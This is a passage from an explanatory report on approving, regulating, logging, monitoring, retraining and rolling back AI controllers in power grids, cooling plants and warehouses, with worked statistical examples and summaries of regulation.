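Several other products with similar descriptions do not control the network. TenneT's ReFlow makes standard security calculations at least ten times faster, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). This can speed up N-1 checks, but ReFlow does not learn what to switch. *Co-Simulation Meets AI* presents GridGPT, a language model that would give guidance to control-room staff. Weather and demand forecasts, like those in the utility cases described earlier, also leave the decision to someone else. A good result from any of these is weak evidence that a learned policy can run a grid safely.

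### Eight operators try a decision tool

TenneT also tested how its staff use GridOptions, as described in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025). All eight senior operators who use the tool took part, one at a time, in the control room. The researchers gave each operator a questionnaire about trust and 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded hours or opening the drawing of a substation. In a second round, three of the operators worked freely on larger tasks while the researchers recorded what they did. These operators then rated the workload and ease of use.

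No operator failed a task, and four completed every task without help. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust. The three operators in the second round rated ease of use at 92 and workload at zero. The researchers had picked two of those three for their excellent results in the first round, so their ratings probably make the tool look better than it is.

The trial shows that experienced staff can find their way around the program. It did not compare their decisions with and without the program, so it cannot show whether using it makes the network safer. The trial also included no poor recommendations, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge. This second omission is more serious for any advisory system, because the main protection is a person noticing bad advice and rejecting it.

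A control-room simulator could test this without risk to the network. Each operator might review ten days of plans, two of which contain a hidden fault, such as meeting every current limit but failing if one line is lost. Even if eight operators caught all 16 faulty plans, they could miss up to 17% in future, so the test would need many more cases or operators before anyone could rely on human review as the last safeguard. Some sessions should put operators under time pressure, since people check advice less carefully when alarms are sounding.

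## Approval, record-keeping and monitoring after release

Before a learned controller or planner goes live, someone with the authority to reject it must approve it. This person should not have helped build the system and may have only a few hours to review it, so the approval file must be short and state the system's weaknesses as clearly as its savings.

### What the approver should receive

The table shows a file for a cooling plant, with invented details.

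| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision handed over | Water temperature and pump speed, every five minutes; staff still choose which chillers are in service |
| Objective and known gaps | Lowest energy use in the plant; omits the building's fans and the wear from frequent changes |
| Limits | Supply water at or below 45°F; only the site manager may change this |
| Test results | 9% saving over 45 days in control, none of them hotter than 30°C |
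| Fallback | The old rules take over within two minutes; staff last tested this in March |
| Person responsible | A named site manager, with a deputy for nights and weekends; both can switch the system off |

The approver can turn the gaps listed in the file into conditions of approval. No test day was hotter than 30°C, so the approver might allow the controller to run only below that temperature until a summer trial is complete. The omission of fan energy is a reason to install another meter before release. A file that lists no gaps should worry the approver, because even careful designers leave something out of an objective.

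A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and offshore oil have written safety cases for decades. Each claim needs evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is sufficient.

Suppose one claim is that a server room will not overheat if the controller fails. Monitoring detects the failure within 5 minutes, the old controller takes over 2 minutes later, and cooling recovers 8 minutes after that, for a total of up to 15 minutes. If the room takes 25 minutes to reach a damaging temperature, there are at least 10 minutes to spare. A drill can measure the first three times, and a heating test can measure the last.

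A reviewer might then point out that a chiller takes two hours to restart, which would invalidate this argument even if the delay caused no trouble during the trial. The designers have to rule out that case or narrow their claim.

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may choose evidence that supports it. An outside reviewer should look for flaws in the argument, and the case should include evidence against approval. Moving the same software from giving advice to automatic control, or to another site, requires a new case because the stated use has changed.

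### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One category covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

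It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exclusion is important for the systems covered here because companies buy nearly all of them to save money. A program that bids a small battery into the market would probably be excluded, but a learned policy that switches power lines to cut costs would probably still count as a safety component, because a bad command could black out a hospital.

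According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is high-risk only if its operator is also a designated critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not at a shopping centre.

The Commission's examples leave some doubt about which systems are high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* classes a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. Two network operators could therefore buy the same product and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is high-risk. The Service Desk also accepts that an error in a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand could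 affect grid stability, but still classes the system as not high-risk because the link to harm is indirect.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. The Commission plans to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). An operator whose system is close to the high-risk boundary should record the reasoning for its classification now and check it against the final text.

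The Act exempts systems that only prepare material for a human decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude from this exemption any system that produces a specific recommendation, so keeping a person in charge does not automatically exempt a system. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

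Delivery and warehouse software may fall under a different category, which covers AI that monitors workers or assigns tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Systems that profile people, for example by predicting their reliability or performance at work, do not qualify for the exemptions. A dispatch system that ranks riders by past lateness is therefore more likely to be high-risk than a cooling controller. The main duties for this category also start on 2 December 2027. Many warehouse robots count as machinery, for which the EU plans separate AI requirements by 2 August 2028.

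Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, document the design, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Companies that use the systems have to assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for a cooling plant, because someone investigating a failure in July may want to see how the controller behaved the previous July.

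A system in use before the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Duties and advice elsewhere

In North America, the reliability organisation NERC writes standards for the high-voltage grid, which become binding once the responsible authorities approve them. A network operator that exceeds a line limit is responsible whether a person or a program chose the action. NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it is only advisory.

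Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several partner countries published non-binding guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to check whether they need AI for the task, test it before use, keep people involved in important decisions and provide a safe way to switch it off. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

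Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, issued guidance in 2025 on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. The guidance describes good practice for energy companies and their technology suppliers. It creates no new duties, but companies must still meet their existing licence conditions when they use AI.

New York has gone further. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so it includes many planners that do not learn.

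The inquiry has only started and has not yet found fault with any utility, although the article's headline calls it an audit. The regulators are worried about faulty settings, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, among other risks. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems. The lists may therefore contain few systems that control equipment.

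| Rule or guidance | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Safety components used by designated critical entities | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, employment | AI that monitors workers or assigns tasks by behaviour or traits | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU machinery law | AI safety functions in machines | Binding; AI requirements planned by 2 August 2028 |
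| European Commission guidelines | How to classify a system | Advice; final version planned for 2026 |
| NERC standards | High-voltage grid operation, with or without AI | Binding |
| NERC white paper | AI in real-time grid operation | Advice |
| Joint cybersecurity principles | AI in industrial control | Advice |
| Ofgem guidance | AI in Britain's energy sector | Advice |
| New York order | AI used by the state's electric, gas and water utilities | Binding duty to report |

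### Records for reconstructing a decision

A utility may have a list of its AI systems and still be unable to explain what one of them did on a given day. An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not explain this, but that was a professional judgement, not based on a survey. Wilden also reports that AI outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use in the industry.

The problem extends beyond utilities. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that an AI system's behaviour is hard to reproduce because it depends on data, configurations and policies as well as the model, which may give different outputs for the same input. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (written with Ana Jankov, November 2026), says that the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. For example, a utility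 that rents its software may have the sensor readings while the supplier has the model.

The table shows a complete record of one invented decision by a cooling controller at 14:05.

| Record | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their times | Supply water 44.8°F at 14:04; weather forecast from 13:00 | Was a reading wrong or out of date? |
| Model version | Version 31, with its settings and random seed | Can engineers run the same model again? |
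| Limits in force | Supply water at or below 45°F, set on 9 June | Was the decision wrong, or the limit? |
| Proposed action | Set the chiller to 47°F | What did the policy choose? |
| Override | Shield changed it to 45°F; operator then chose 44°F because of a noisy pump | Who or what changed the action, and why? |
| Executed action | 44°F, read back from the chiller | What did the equipment receive? |
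| Outcome | Supply water 44.3°F and power 412 kW at 14:20 | What happened next? |

Recording proposed and executed actions separately prevents the common mistake of crediting the policy with corrections made by staff. If staff correct ten bad proposals out of a hundred and the log contains only the executed actions, the policy will look safe enough to run without staff review.

Rerunning the model shows which action it chose but not necessarily why. For a planner or a controller that searches, the record should include the best few alternatives, their predicted results and any alternatives that a limit ruled out. If the solver found no acceptable plan, the record should include that too.

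A single plant can easily store full records. A controller that records 200 numbers every five minutes, at eight bytes each, produces about 170 MB a year. A dispatcher that handles millions of orders a day may have to limit full records to overrides, anything that led to a complaint, and a random sample of orders.

An operator can test its records by choosing 20 past decisions at random each quarter and asking an engineer from another team to explain them using only the records. If the supplier holds part of the evidence, the contract should give the operator access to it and require the supplier to keep old model versions. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs.

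### What to monitor

Sensor faults can mislead both the controller and the people checking it, as in the cooling plants, so monitoring needs independent comparisons. Physics provides some of them. In US units, the cooling that a plant delivers is

tons of cooling = gallons per minute × temperature difference in °F / 24

At a flow of 1,200 gallons a minute and a temperature difference of 10°F, the plant delivers 500 tons of cooling. If the readings from the chillers' own instruments total 430 tons, at least one reading is wrong. A sensor that reports exactly the same value for hours is also worth inspecting.

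The right response to a limit violation depends on the kind of limit. A command outside its allowed range means that the software has a fault, so one case is enough to switch to the fallback. A measurement can drift slightly past its limit without a fault, so staff need to know how far, how long and how often it does so. Operators should also count the actions that a shield blocks. If the count rises from two a day to thirty, either the policy or the plant has changed.

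To detect distribution shift, an operator can compare recent inputs with the training data. One common measure, the population stability index, divides an input into ranges and calculates

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 5% of the hours in the training data were hotter than 30°C, but 20% of last month's hours were. The population stability index is then 0.15 × ln(0.20/0.05) + (−0.15) × ln(0.80/0.95) = 0.23. Credit-risk analysts often treat 0.1 as a sign of some change and 0.25 as a sign of a large one. But the index can miss unusual combinations of conditions. For example, hot days and almost empty buildings may each be common in the training data but never occur together.

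Comparing the model's predictions with what happened is the faster check. A divergence between the proxy and the goal usually takes longer to appear, and detecting it requires data from outside the reward, including data on harms to workers and neighbours that a company may not normally record. For example, a shop's stockout rate might improve while complaints about missing products rise from 40 to 55 a week. In a single week, this could be chance, since the difference is only about one and a half times the usual variation. If it continued for four weeks, the totals would be 160 and 220, a difference of about three times the usual variation, and the managers should re-examine the objective.

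### How long a lost saving can go unnoticed

Suppose a controller saves 10% of a plant's energy at first, then loses 2 percentage points as the equipment ages. The measured saving varies by about 4 points from week to week, and the variations are independent. The number of weeks needed to detect the loss is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) · s / d)²

where s is the weekly noise and d is the change to detect. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The result is (2.8 × 4/2)² = 31.4, so the test takes about 32 weeks. A 4-point loss would take 8 weeks, and an 8-point loss would take 2.

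The wait is often longer than 32 weeks. The formula assumes that the original 10% is known exactly. If it was also estimated from noisy weeks, the operator needs about 63 weeks of data before the change and 63 after it. Weather makes neighbouring weeks similar, and a correlation of 0.3 between one week and the next would raise the 32 weeks to almost 60. The operator also needs to estimate what the old controller would have used. Running the old controller one day a month, as suggested earlier, gives only 12 days of data a year, which is too few to measure a 2-point change.

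The formula assumes that the operator chooses the length of the test in advance and checks once. For continuous monitoring, engineers often use a cumulative sum, which adds up small shortfalls:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + expected saving − measured saving − 1)

The 1 is half the change to detect, which here is a loss of 2 percentage points. If the expected saving is 10% and the measured savings are 6, 9, 12 and 5%, the sum goes to 3, 3, 0 and 4. With an alarm threshold of 20, the method detects a 2-point loss after 17 weeks on average and gives a false alarm about once every 2.7 years. Raising the threshold to 32 reduces false alarms to about one every 14 years but delays detection to 29 weeks.

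Prediction errors can give an earlier warning. If the model's power predictions are usually off by 5% and develop a steady error of 2%, the same formula gives 49 predictions, or about four hours at five-minute steps. Errors a few minutes apart are similar, so detection would take days in practice, still much less than 32 weeks. However, a model can predict power well and still choose poor settings, so the operator needs both checks.

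Averages such as the weekly energy saving cannot protect equipment. Suppose a valve sticks and a server room at 24°C warms by half a degree a minute. It reaches 32°C in 16 of the week's 10,080 minutes, so the weekly saving hardly changes. The saving may even rise, because supplying too little cooling uses less energy. The room needs a temperature alarm that has its own sensor and starts the fallback without waiting for a statistical test. Alarms on pressure, flow and lost connections should work the same way.

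### Retraining is a new release

Retraining can fix a model that no longer fits its plant, but it produces a different policy, and the old test results may not apply to it. A company that retrains every six weeks, as Alibaba aims to do, releases about nine policies a year. If each has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 9%.

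When a drop in performance prompts retraining, the new training data may contain the fault that caused the drop. If a warehouse miscounts its stock for three weeks and the training window is 90 days, almost a quarter of the data is wrong. Engineers should find out why performance fell before they retrain. They should also run the old and new policies on the same month of inputs and inspect the largest differences in their decisions, because two policies with the same average score can order very different amounts of a particular product.

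When only the data has changed, a company can use a shorter approval process, with automatic tests, a comparison with the current version and a brief limited release. A new reward, sensor, limit or site requires full approval, as does giving the system more authority. Some systems, such as Lyft's matcher, update their values continuously, so nobody can approve each update. The approver can instead limit how far the values may move in a day and require a way to freeze them.

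The AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require another one, but other substantial changes do. It is less clear how this applies to systems already in use when the duties start, because they may never have had a first assessment where planned changes could be listed. Routine retraining with the same design and purpose probably would not end their exemption from these duties, but a major redesign would.

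### Practising rollback and keeping skills

Switching back to an earlier version does not undo what the faulty version has already done. If an ordering policy buys 1,000 unnecessary units a day and staff notice after ten days, rollback prevents further unnecessary orders, but 10,000 units are still on their way. A rollback drill for this policy should include finding those orders and cancelling them with the suppliers.

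Some drills should take place at night, without the engineers who built the system, and with the network link down. Staff should time each step, from noticing the fault to restoring normal operation, and compare the total with the time assumed in the safety case. They should also check that the previous version can read current data, since a renamed sensor may be enough to stop it. Ten successful drills out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

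A fallback to human control also requires people who can still do the job. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, then leaves them to handle the hardest situations. If a control room has five shifts and the system fails twice a year, each shift takes over about once every two and a half years.

Grid operators still expect to depend on their staff's skills. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026) rules out autonomous operation at PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid across all or part of 13 US states. Khan calls human operators' discretion more important than ever and lists operator training among the possible uses of AI at PJM.

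Before introducing the new system, a company should record how quickly and accurately its staff handle a set of simulated faults, then repeat the exercise every year. While an advisory tool is in use, operators can write down their own decision in a sample of cases before they see the tool's advice. If an operator's performance starts to decline, more simulator sessions or more shifts without the tool can make up for the lost practice.
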